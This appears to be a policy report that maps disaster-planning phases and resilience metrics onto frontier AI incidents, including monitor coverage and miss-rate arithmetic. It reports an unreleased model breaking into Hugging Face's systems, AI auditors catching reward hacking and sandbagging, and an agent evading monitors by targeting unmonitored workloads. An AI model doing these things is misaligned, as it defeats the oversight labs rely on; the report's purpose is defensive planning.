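# Applying the phases and metrics of disaster planning to frontier AI incidents

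## What is the disaster-planning cycle, and what counts as an AI incident?

Emergency managers use the disaster-planning cycle to divide their work into phases. The most common version has four: mitigation and preparedness before a disaster, response during it, and recovery afterwards. State and federal officials in the United States developed it for floods, storms, earthquakes and accidents, and disaster agencies and charities elsewhere now use some form of it. Companies that train the most capable AI models need similar plans for events such as a model helping an attacker break into a hospital's network, or a model getting out of its test environment. Whether the disaster planners' phases can structure those plans depends first on how the phases and "AI incident" are defined, and people in both fields disagree about their own terms.

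### Where the phases came from

American offices used to plan for disasters separately, one hazard at a time. Arkansas Tech University's textbook *Introduction to Emergency Management* quotes a 1982 study of one community that had a county disaster plan, a separate plan for each school, a storm manual at the utility, plans at the police and fire departments, and several others. Few of these plans mentioned the others.

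The National Governors' Association, which represents the heads of the US states, proposed a remedy called "comprehensive emergency management". The term first appeared in the association's 1978 report on emergency preparedness. In May 1979 the association followed this with a guide for governors and their staff, *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979). The guide's case histories had hypothetical outcomes because most states did not yet practise the new approach. President Carter's reorganisation had created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that April, and the new agency took up the idea. Bea (2002), in *Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security*, a report for the US Congress, credits state emergency officials with much of the push for it.

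In the governors' scheme, "comprehensive" meant that one plan should serve for all hazards and cover every phase of an emergency. Covering every phase was partly a correction, because officials had concentrated on preparedness since the Second World War. The scheme made preparedness one of four phases.

### One flood, four phases

*Emergency Management*, a FEMA training course for emergency managers, starts with the example of a calm river that runs through a town and harms nobody until torrential rain makes it flood. The same example can illustrate all four phases of the disaster-planning cycle.

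Mitigation makes a flood less likely or reduces its effects. A town can forbid new building on its floodplain, or require houses there to stand on columns. Federal officials publish maps of the flood zones and help owners raise or move their homes.

Preparedness is work that makes a good response possible. The town needs a plan, people trained to carry it out, and equipment, so it marks evacuation routes, runs exercises, and stocks boats.

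The response phase covers the flood itself and the period immediately after. Crews evacuate streets, search for the missing, assess the damage and try to stop it from spreading.

In short-term recovery, the town restores vital services to a minimum level. Long-term recovery can take months or years and lasts until the area has returned to its earlier condition or reached a better one. If the town moves its lowest-lying district and turns the land into a park, that recovery work also mitigates the next flood, which is why planners draw the phases as a circle.

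Some schemes have only three phases because they do not count preparedness separately. For example, a model of road networks uses mitigation, emergency response and recovery, and gives each phase its own metric. One can argue for merging mitigation and preparedness, since both happen before the event and are hard to distinguish. *Emergency Management* counts roof reinforcement as mitigation, whereas the National Academies' *Preparing for Terrorism* (2002) counts hardening buildings as preparedness.

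Mitigation and preparedness should be kept apart because they fail in different ways. A house raised on columns stays dry in a flood without anyone having to act, but an evacuation plan works only if people carry it out. Similarly, an AI developer could spend heavily on protections for its models and still have nobody on call on a Sunday night. Treating both as a single "before" phase would hide that gap.

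Other organisations divide the work differently. FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101* lists the five "mission areas" of current US federal policy: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. China's emergency law has four phases, with different boundaries. Stute, Maass and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical insights for designing Information and Communication Technology for International Disaster Response*, found that the United Nations uses the usual four phases, while many charities split the aftermath more finely, into search and rescue, emergency relief, early recovery, longer-term recovery and community development. They explain that charities often stay in a country long after the disaster. The number of phases seems to depend on the work an organisation does, so a scheme for AI developers need not copy FEMA's.

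### The objection that phases overlap

The sociologist David Neal argued in *Reconsidering the phases of disaster* (1997) against treating the phases as separate periods, because they overlap, recur and have several dimensions at once. Later critics still cite this objection.

Response and recovery overlapped after a tornado struck Lancaster, Texas, on April 25, 1994, killing three people and destroying 258 homes. *Transition from Response to Recovery* (Neal, 1995) describes how a field team reached the town within 36 hours, returned several times and interviewed more than 20 people from the organisations involved. The interviewers avoided the words "response" and "recovery" so as not to suggest those categories, and Neal then charted when each activity began and ended. Most of the work in the first two days was response. Response and early recovery ran side by side for the next two to four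 days, and recovery predominated by the fifth or sixth day.

Some activities belonged to both phases at once. Volunteers and prisoners who cleared bricks from the streets stacked them against a wall, ready for rebuilding months later. The emergency shelter in a school closed early because the superintendent needed to restart classes, so a recovery decision ended a response activity. Neal called the analysis preliminary, and it covers only one moderate tornado in one town. But a 1979 report by the governors' association, which Neal quotes, had already described the relationship between the phases as "not even linear".

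Different groups also pass through the phases at different speeds. One family may be moving into a permanent home while another is still in a shelter. *The Disaster Cycle*, a lecture page from California State University, Long Beach, describes a study of two Californian towns after the 1992 Humboldt County earthquakes, in which Rio Dell lagged well behind its richer neighbour, Ferndale. The page also reports that Haas, Kates and Bowden proposed in 1977 that each stage after a disaster lasts ten times as long as the one before, so one week of emergency response would mean ten weeks of restoration and a hundred of reconstruction. Critics mostly accepted the order of the stages but rejected the tenfold ratio as falsely precise.

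Defenders of the phases concede nearly all of this. Haas and colleagues themselves called the divisions arbitrary and useful only for distinguishing the main functions people perform in a period. Neal also thought the phases were a good heuristic. Bosher, Chmutina and Van Niekerk (2021), in *Stop going around in circles*, dislike the circular diagram because a loop that begins and ends with a disaster makes the next one look inevitable. But they keep the phases, which they think have "rightly endured" because they match the operational work.

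On this reading, the phases classify decisions by their purpose rather than their date. How to stack the bricks was a recovery decision, even though someone made it during the emergency. This reading seems good enough for planning, and it applies easily to AI. Suppose an AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf through other software) has started deleting customers' files. One team cuts off its access, a second restores files from backups, and a third adds the case to the tests that the next model must pass. The teams are carrying out response, recovery and mitigation on the same afternoon, and some customers have their files back while others are still losing them. The drawback is that a measure such as "time to recovery" means little until someone has named the activity and the group of people it refers to.

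### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or breaches a safety limit. The harm criterion follows the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The safety-limit criterion covers events such as a model's escape from a test network, which defeats a protection the developer relied on even if nobody is hurt. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm, such as when a model tries to leave the test network and the network's own controls stop it. For the town on the river, a near miss is a night when the water rises to the top of the levee but does not spill over.

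Official definitions of an AI incident differ widely. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which came out of a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, compares four. Two come from laws (the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53), one from the OECD and one from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

| Where the definition comes from | Term | What it covers | Events without harm |
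|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI incident | Harm, direct or indirect, for example to people's health or human rights, to property, to the environment or to the running of critical infrastructure | Separate term: "AI hazard" |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Included |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | Excluded |
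| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Severe harms that a model causes or enables, including help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and evasion of the developer's control | Evasion of control may qualify |

If a model reaches an outside server during a test and does no damage there, the editors of the AI Incident Database could log the event as an incident, the OECD would classify it as a hazard, and it would not count under the European definition. Two companies that had the same events in a year could therefore publish very different incident totals by using different definitions, which affects any metric based on incident counts.

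Some of the experts in London would limit incidents to accidents and malfunctions, while others would add deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with a faked video. Misuse belongs in any plan for frontier AI, and the words "development, use or malfunction" cover it. The experts also disagreed about diffuse effects, such as widespread job losses from automation. However important they are, these effects fit a phase scheme badly because they have no identifiable start from which to time a response.

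A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists its own members as the organisations at the frontier: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This list shows the Forum's membership and doesn't define the term, and the Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies.

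Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including in tests, without public release. The Future Society notes that dangerous behaviour often shows up there first. Unlike the flood in the river town, which everyone there can see, an incident in internal deployment may begin and end with only the company's own staff able to notice it.

### Three meanings of "mitigation"

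In disaster planning, mitigation is work done before the event. AI companies often use the word for a protection on a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. Security teams use it for limiting the damage once an attack has begun. The Frontier Model Forum uses the last two senses in its account of incident response, where "mitigation" is a step in handling an incident and "mitigations" are safeguards that a company might adjust in response to one.

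The two meanings of "mitigation" overlap, which can cause confusion. A filter that an AI company installs before release is a mitigation in both senses, but to a planner the same filter switched on during an attack is part of the response. A planner's mitigation also includes measures that are not protections on a model, such as deciding not to release it, the closest equivalent an AI company has to leaving a floodplain empty. This report uses "mitigation" for measures taken before an event to make harm less likely or smaller, "safeguard" for a technical or organisational protection on a model, and "containment" for stopping an incident from causing further harm.

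### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief in May 2026 to separate three activities that people in the field tend to run together.

Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is not triggered by a particular event, and it depends on trust. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and they may use what they learn to strengthen their incident plans.

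Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority that an event has met set criteria. The notice goes one way, and the law usually requires it.

Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of this work. The term is broader than "response" in disaster planning, where recovery is a separate phase. A company's "incident response plan" could therefore cover both phases or stop at containment.

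Near misses show why the separation matters. The Forum expects many of them to fall below the threshold for a formal report and considers voluntary sharing a better fit. It warns that a broad duty to report would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger the duty. The Forum prefers narrow definitions, as might be expected of a group that represents the companies that would have to file the reports. The Future Society instead recommends broad legal definitions, with duties that grow with severity, but it also leaves near misses to voluntary channels. Under either approach, an authority that counts only mandatory reports will miss many of the events from which developers could learn with the least harm.

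The Forum also warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the ability to respond to them, just as a town that reports a rising river immediately may still have no rescue boats.

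## How does disaster planning give each phase its own metric?

Checking whether a river town owns rescue boats is much easier than judging how well it would come through a flood. The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) found no standard metric for disaster resilience and no agreed definition on which to base one. *Scenario-Based Optimization of Network Resilience* (2025) found that, after more than two decades of research, there is still no widely accepted definition of what it means for a city's road system to be working.

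In *A Stage-wise Decision Framework for Transportation Network Resilience Planning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) used three metrics for roads instead of one. Most earlier studies they reviewed dealt with a decision at a single point in time, and the measures varied from study to study. They argue that a planner's aims and limits depend on when the decision falls. A year before an earthquake, the planner has a budget and wants stronger bridges, but an hour after it, the planner has almost no time and wants ambulances to get through. Their model, the three-phase scheme for roads mentioned earlier, therefore gives each phase a metric suited to its decisions.

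No published work appears to have applied these metrics to AI, though writers on AI have borrowed the phases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, response and recovery as steps for handling an AI system operating outside human control. It proposes judging recovery by continuity of government as well as speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts protective measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards.

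### Four attributes, three decisions

Zhang and colleagues took their definition of resilience from Bruneau and colleagues, who in 2003 proposed a way to measure how well communities withstand earthquakes. A resilient community reduces hazards in advance, contains the effects of a disaster, and recovers with as little social disruption as possible. Resilience has four attributes in their scheme. Robustness is the ability to withstand the event. Redundancy means having alternatives when something fails, such as a second bridge. Resourcefulness is the ability to find money, people and materials for the response, and rapidity is the speed of recovery.

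On a graph of a town's performance over time, robustness appears as a shallow drop when the disaster strikes, and rapidity as a steep climb afterwards. Redundancy and resourcefulness help to explain why the drop is shallow or the climb steep. A planner can influence these attributes at different times, and with different means:

| | Mitigation | Emergency response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which bridges to strengthen | Which bridges to patch first | In what order to rebuild |
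| Objective | Keep routes open through the earthquake | Reconnect people to hospitals | Restore normal traffic |
| Main constraint | Money | Time | Repair crews and materials |
| Metric | Reliability-weighted pathways (RIPW) | Emergency-facility-weighted pathways (EIPW) | Traffic-weighted pathways (TIPW) |

All three metrics start from a count of independent pathways. Two pathways between the same places are independent if they share no stretch of road, though they may cross at a junction. Zhang and colleagues chose this count because a study of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California had linked spare routes to resilience. They decided against counting every possible route because that takes impractically long in a large network, and because many routes share the same road, so one collapsed bridge could change the total drastically.

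### The three metrics in a town with three bridges

An invented example shows how the metrics work. A town has a hospital, a suburb and a centre. A separate road joins each pair of places, and each road crosses one bridge. Any two places therefore have two independent pathways between them, the direct road and the detour through the third place.

| Bridge | Chance of surviving the earthquake | Damage when it comes (0 to 4) | Vehicles a day | Time to rebuild |
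|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital–centre | 0.5 | 4 (complete) | 5,000 | 280 days |
| Hospital–suburb | 0.8 | 3 (extensive) | 5,000 | 100 days |
| Suburb–centre | 0.9 | 2 (moderate) | 20,000 | 20 days |

**Mitigation.** RIPW estimates how many pathways would survive. A pathway works only if every road on it does, so its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its roads. The metric adds up the reliabilities of the pathways between two places and averages the result over all pairs:

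RIPW = average over all pairs of places of Σₖ ∏ₗ qₗ

Here k runs over the independent pathways between two places, l runs over the roads on a pathway, and q is the chance that a road survives. Between the hospital and the suburb, the direct road contributes 0.8 and the detour contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, for a total of 1.25. The total is 1.22 between the hospital and the centre, and 1.30 between the suburb and the centre. RIPW is the average of these three totals, 1.26.

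Suppose the town can afford to make one bridge earthquake-proof. It should choose the hospital–centre bridge, because strengthening it would raise RIPW to 1.71, compared with 1.42 for the hospital–suburb bridge and 1.33 for the suburb–centre bridge.

Because real bridges differ in cost, Zhang and colleagues set two conflicting objectives, the highest RIPW and the lowest cost. Their search algorithm produces a range of plans, each with the highest RIPW it could find for its cost, and officials pick one that fits their budget.

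**Emergency response.** The town strengthened nothing, and the earthquake has happened. Survival chances no longer matter, because crews can see which bridges are down. EIPW counts open pathways to hospitals and other emergency facilities:

EIPW = average over all pairs of a district and a hospital of Σₖ ∏ₗ sₗ

The value of s is 1 for a passable road and 0 for an impassable one. Zhang and colleagues treat a bridge as passable up to damage grade 2. Both bridges to the hospital have damage above that grade, so EIPW has fallen from 2 to 0. Zhang and colleagues assume that a crew needs an average of 20 hours to open a temporary crossing at an extensively damaged bridge and 35 hours at a completely damaged one. Either crossing would give both districts one pathway to the hospital and bring EIPW to 1. The crew should go to the hospital–suburb bridge, because opening a crossing there takes 15 hours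 less.

EIPW is an average, so it doesn't show whether a district is cut off. It would also be 1 if the suburb had two open pathways to the hospital and the centre had none. Zhang and colleagues address this in their rule for choosing repairs. They look for the schedule that takes the least time to give every district at least one open pathway to some hospital, with a limit on how many repair teams can work at once.

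**Recovery.** People now want to get to work as well as to hospital, and a half-usable road is worth something. TIPW gives more weight to busy pathways and partial credit to damaged roads:

TIPW = average over all pairs of places of Σₖ wₖ ∏ₗ (1 − dₗ/4)

Here d is the damage grade. The weight w is the pathway's share of the traffic between two places, multiplied by the number of pathways between them. A pathway's traffic is the pre-earthquake traffic on its quietest road. Between the suburb and the centre, the direct road has 20,000 vehicles a day and the detour has 5,000, so their weights are 1.6 and 0.4. All other pathways in the town have a weight of 1. This weighting counts every pair of places equally and uses traffic only to weight the alternative routes between them.

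TIPW has fallen from 2 to 0.39. Temporary crossings don't change it, because crews still have to rebuild those bridges properly. With one crew, rebuilding all three bridges takes 400 days in any order. If the crew rebuilds suburb–centre first, then hospital–suburb, then hospital–centre, TIPW passes 1 after 120 days. In the reverse order, TIPW passes 1 after 380 days.

These two schedules have the same total recovery time, so Zhang and colleagues add a second objective, the skew of the recovery trajectory, which is meant to favour schedules that restore traffic early. The town should therefore start with the suburb–centre bridge, which is busy and quick to repair. In each phase, the crew or the money has gone to a different bridge first.

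The partial credit depends on a debatable choice about how to combine the service levels of a pathway's roads. The 2018 formula multiplies them. An earlier version of the model, in Zhang's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Resilience-Based Performance Modeling and Decision Optimization for Transportation Network*, gives the pathway the service level of its worst road. A pathway with one road at a quarter of normal service and another at half would score 0.125 under the 2018 formula and 0.25 under the dissertation's. Yet the two works report identical results for the same real network, so one of the printed formulas probably did not produce them.

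### An earthquake in Shelby County

Zhang and colleagues tried the model on the main highways of Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis. Their network has 46 road segments, 34 junctions and destinations, 24 bridges and 10 hospitals, eight of them downtown. They simulated a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on the nearby New Madrid fault. They calculated the results from assumed damage and repair times, not from any agency's actual performance.

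| Metric | Before the earthquake | After the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| RIPW (reliability) | 1.697 | 0.635 |
| EIPW (access to hospitals) | 1.89 | 0.55 |
| TIPW (traffic) | 1.752 | 0.578 |

For mitigation, Zhang and colleagues highlight four plans. Strengthening three bridges for about $160,000 raises the expected RIPW after the earthquake from 0.635 to 0.82. Strengthening nine for $447,000 raises it to 1.00, which they interpret as an average of one reliable pathway between any two places. Twelve bridges for $831,000 give 1.23, and twenty for $1.33 million give 1.46. The first $160,000 raises RIPW nearly twice as much per dollar as the next $287,000.

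A county can't always reach a larger plan by adding to the cheapest one. One bridge is in the $160,000 plan and the most expensive plan, but not in the two middle plans, where strengthening its neighbours is better value. A county that expects more money next year might therefore choose differently now.

In the emergency phase, eight bridges are impassable, three of the 34 locations have lost all access to a hospital, and two repair teams are available. The algorithm selects bridge 345, whose temporary repair reconnects all three locations in 20 hours. Zhang and colleagues assumed that patching one extensively damaged bridge takes 20 hours, so the model's own results are the choice of bridge and the finding that one repair is enough.

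In the recovery phase, 19 bridges need repair and crews can work on five at once. Zhang and colleagues compare the best schedule with a worse one that also takes 300 days. The best schedule brings TIPW to 1.0 after 88 days, while the other takes 178. The best schedule starts with eight lightly or moderately damaged bridges on busy roads, and repairing them raises TIPW by 34% in 34 days. It also starts early on the three completely damaged bridges, because one of them takes 287 days to repair.

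Recovery also depends on when repair crews become available. Zhang's dissertation compares three communities with the same invented network of 37 bridges. The wealthy community can repair six bridges at a time for seven months, then four, then two. The poor one starts with two, then four, then six, because outside help arrives late. The middle-income one can repair four at a time throughout. The wealthy and middle-income communities finish at about the same time, but the wealthy one gets back to an average of one pathway between places two months sooner. The poor community finishes three months after both.

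### Why one metric for all phases would mislead

Three of the Shelby County bridges show how much the priorities change:

| | Bridge 390 | Bridge 345 | Bridge 231 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reliability in the earthquake | 0.347 | 0.408 | 0.781 |
| Highlighted plans that strengthen it | All four | The two most expensive | The most expensive |
| Role in the emergency | Alternative to 345, but 15 hours slower | First to patch | None, since it is still passable |
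| Vehicles a day | 2,040 | 84,090 | 113,830 |
| Time to rebuild | 287 days | 108 days | 4 days |

Strengthening bridge 390 before the earthquake is good value because the bridge is weak, the work is fairly cheap, and many routes use it. If an emergency manager used the same ranking after the earthquake, a team might go to bridge 390 first, and three places would wait 35 hours for hospital access instead of 20. Bridge 231 hardly matters until recovery, when four days' work on it helps more drivers than work on any other damaged bridge.

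The two cheapest retrofit plans leave out bridge 345, the one that matters most in the emergency phase. A planner who cared most about ambulances might well pay for that bridge first. However, both plans strengthen bridge 390, which could also connect the stranded places to hospitals if it held. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether it would. Their emergency phase starts from damage to an unstrengthened network, so it is unclear how much a given retrofit plan would help ambulances.

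Zhang's dissertation first combines reliability, traffic, route length and distance to emergency facilities in one weighted score, which Zhang praises for letting planners compare options on a common basis. In a later chapter, Zhang splits the score into the three metrics and argues that a metric containing too much information can become insensitive to the one aspect that matters for a decision. This is plausible, since a score that mixes hospital access with commuter traffic can rise while a district remains cut off. But Zhang used the combined score on an invented network and the separate metrics on Shelby County, so the case for separate metrics rests on examples like the three bridges, not on a direct comparison of the decisions the two approaches lead to.

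Engineers can also avoid relying on a single number by plotting one measure of performance over time and reading several metrics off the curve. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, groups these metrics into magnitude (how far service fell), duration (how long it took to return), integral (the total service lost) and rate (how fast service fell or recovered). The integral would readily distinguish Shelby County's two repair schedules. However, all these metrics describe the same quantity, so a planner with a curve of traffic cannot learn from it whether ambulances can get through.

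*Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a review of resilience measures, notes that many assessments use a single curve from a single event, a problem that affects both approaches. Such a curve shows how a system coped with that event, but it is much weaker evidence of the system's general ability to cope. Comparing curves from several kinds of disruption would reveal more. The Shelby County study varies its estimates of cost, damage and repair time, but it considers only one earthquake.

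### What the model takes for granted

The model needs a complete map of what can fail and how the parts connect. In the Shelby County model, only bridges can fail. Zhang's dissertation acknowledges that other parts of the road system are also vulnerable, that a flood would cause a different pattern of damage, and that traffic lights need electricity. A planner who left a dependency off the map would get a reassuring score, with no sign that anything was missing.

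Planners also need failure rates, which for bridges usually come from engineering models of how structures respond to shaking. Zhang and colleagues assume they can estimate each bridge's figures to within about 15%. Oddly, they list the expected damage as "extensive" for a bridge with a reliability of 0.887 but as "none" for one with a reliability of 0.482.

Estimates of the hazard can be much further apart. Zhang and colleagues cite a chance of more than 90% of an earthquake of magnitude 6 to 7 in the New Madrid zone within 50 years. The US Geological Survey (USGS) puts the chance of magnitude 6 or more at 25 to 40%, and the chance of a repeat of the great earthquakes of 1811–12 at 7 to 10%. The simulated earthquake is in the larger class, which according to USGS means magnitudes of about 7.5 to 8.0. The chance of an earthquake affects whether $447,000 is well spent, but it doesn't change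 the scores, because they describe what happens if the earthquake occurs.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that bridges fail independently of each other, and call this conservative. They are right for a single pathway, because if bridges tend to survive together, the formula underestimates how often a pathway over several of them survives. But when there are spare routes, the same RIPW can go with quite different risks of being cut off. Suppose two places are connected by two bridges, each with a 50% chance of surviving. RIPW, the average number of reliable pathways, is 1 however the failures are related, but the chance of losing both bridges is 25% if they fail independently and 50% if they always fail together.

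The hazard must also not react to the defences. An attacker might look for the bridge that the county failed to strengthen, but where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on which bridges are strong. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with two possible attacks. Both sides initially believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. A defender who follows a standard analysis would expect attack B and put all the resources into defending against it.

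If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. If the attacker could learn little in advance, concentrating on B would be the better choice. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of protecting several sites. They find that a planner should concentrate resources where they achieve most against chance events, but spread them against an adversary to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Zhang and colleagues' retrofit plans follow the approach for chance events, which would suit accidental AI failures better than deliberate misuse.

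Finally, the recovery metric is appropriate only when the state before the disaster is worth restoring. Zhang and colleagues regard the network as recovered when TIPW returns to its old level, using the traffic patterns from before the earthquake. By this measure, a district that had one bad road before the earthquake counts as fully recovered when it has one bad road again. If a town turns a flooded district into a park, the old traffic pattern is the wrong target. Similarly, the previous version of a model would be the wrong target for an AI developer if a fault in that version had caused the incident.

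## What can a lab measure before an incident?

A planner scoring a road network before an earthquake needs to know which routes cross each bridge and how likely the bridge is to survive. AI developers need similar facts about their safeguards. Before an incident, they test what a model can do, strengthen its protections when the results pass a threshold, and monitor the model in use. Many of the resulting numbers measure the developer's effort and are little evidence of how much harm that effort would prevent.

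### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might have, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. When tests indicate that a model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Similarly, a river town could require its levee to be raised if engineers estimate that the worst likely flood would exceed a certain height. Both thresholds concern the hazard, so reaching one doesn't show whether the safeguards or the levee will work.

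*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published company policies. Nine have capability thresholds, all twelve include protections for released models, and eight set conditions for halting development. Most companies describe their thresholds in words and rely less on benchmark scores than xAI and Magic do.

Three of these policies have since changed or are due to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, as Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which the company has kept current.

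| | Thresholds | What follows when a model reaches one | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, potential for sabotage by the AI itself, automated research | Planned safeguards for each threshold, with the company's reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months | Reports include internal models with significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research |
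| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security controls at High, full safeguards at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, plus lower Tracked Capability Levels for earlier warning | Review of a safety case, a detailed argument that the remaining risk is manageable | Same review for large-scale internal use of models that are advanced at AI research |

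Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so its policy calls for a strong argument that the model is safe. This lets the company adopt better tests as they appear, but outsiders have to judge an argument, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. One threshold is numerical. Anthropic treats research as automated if AI progress reaches, or seems likely to reach, twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause.

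Passing a threshold also triggers less than it used to. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its current policy contains plans it expects to carry out by itself and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

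A developer may have to act before it knows whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have gone 25 days without the extra monitoring.

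Safeguards that apply only once a model is released don't protect against incidents during testing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while no monitor was running on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Researchers first keep the model in an isolated environment. The company tests its behaviour and monitors it closely during internal deployment, and adds protections against misuse when outside users get access.

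### Inputs, coverage and performance

Inputs are the easiest things to measure, such as whether a plan exists or how many resources a company commits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. An auditor could check that the documents exist. The computing power used for monitoring is also an input. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company could write the documents and run the monitor but still catch few problems.

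Coverage is the share of a lab's workloads on which a safeguard operates. It depends heavily on which workloads the lab counts in the total. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of traffic from its internal coding agents was unmonitored. In August, OpenAI said it had not been monitoring all training runs and other uses of models with tools. Both statements can be true because coding agents are only some of the models OpenAI uses internally. But anyone who read only the March figure would have thought monitoring was nearly complete. By November, OpenAI was reporting that it monitored all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

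"Monitored" can also mean logged, scanned by software, or read by people. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI-development activities and has AI systems search them for problems. A lab might log everything, have software scan most of it, and have people read a tiny fraction, so it should publish a coverage figure for each.

Performance is whether the safeguard works where it operates. A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad actions it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. For protections against misuse, a lab can also record how many hours skilled testers need to defeat them and how long its staff take to fix a reported weakness.

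*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) studied how well AI models find misbehaviour in other agents' logs. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. Detection rates for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) ranged from 71% to 81%, all on synthetic cases. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only two in five alarms were genuine.

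A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and is useless. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, therefore uses a score that counts both kinds of error:

score = share of bad behaviour flagged × share of harmless behaviour left alone

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 on this measure, and one that flags at random scores 0.25. But a monitor with a high score can create an unmanageable workload if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor flags 98% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It scores 0.93, catches 980 harmful actions, and raises 49,950 false alarms. Reviewing the false alarms at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work.

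Measuring only the AI monitor's miss rate would overstate a lab's protection, because human reviewers also make mistakes. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which AI monitors flag suspicious transcripts and people judge whether the activity is concerning. If the monitor flags 95% of bad actions and the reviewers recognise 90% of those, the lab catches 85.5% overall.

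### Why coverage matters as much as accuracy

The same multiplication applies to coverage. If a monitor runs on only 60% of workloads and catches 95% of the bad actions in them, it catches 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of all bad actions. Raising the catch rate to 99% would increase the total to only 59.4%, while running the existing monitor on 80% of workloads would increase it to 76%.

If OpenAI's estimate of monitoring overhead held at another lab, extending monitoring from 60% of workloads to all of them would take an extra 8% of the computing power the lab uses to run models. The lab would then catch 95% of bad actions, so extending coverage looks like a better use of money than improving the monitor.

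The calculation assumes that bad actions are spread evenly over the workloads. They may well be concentrated on unmonitored ones, because experimental set-ups are harder to connect to a monitor and a new kind of failure might appear there first. If only 30% of the bad actions occur on monitored workloads, the monitor catches 28.5% of the total. An agent that knows where the monitor runs and is trying to avoid detection could push that figure towards zero.

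### When safeguards fail together

Developers usually install several safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. Suppose a filter on users' requests and a monitor on their accounts each miss 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the filter. If the two safeguards fail independently, the monitor misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if the monitor misses half of the requests that get past the filter, 50 get past both, or 5%. That is five times as many, even though each safeguard still misses 10% of harmful requests on its own.

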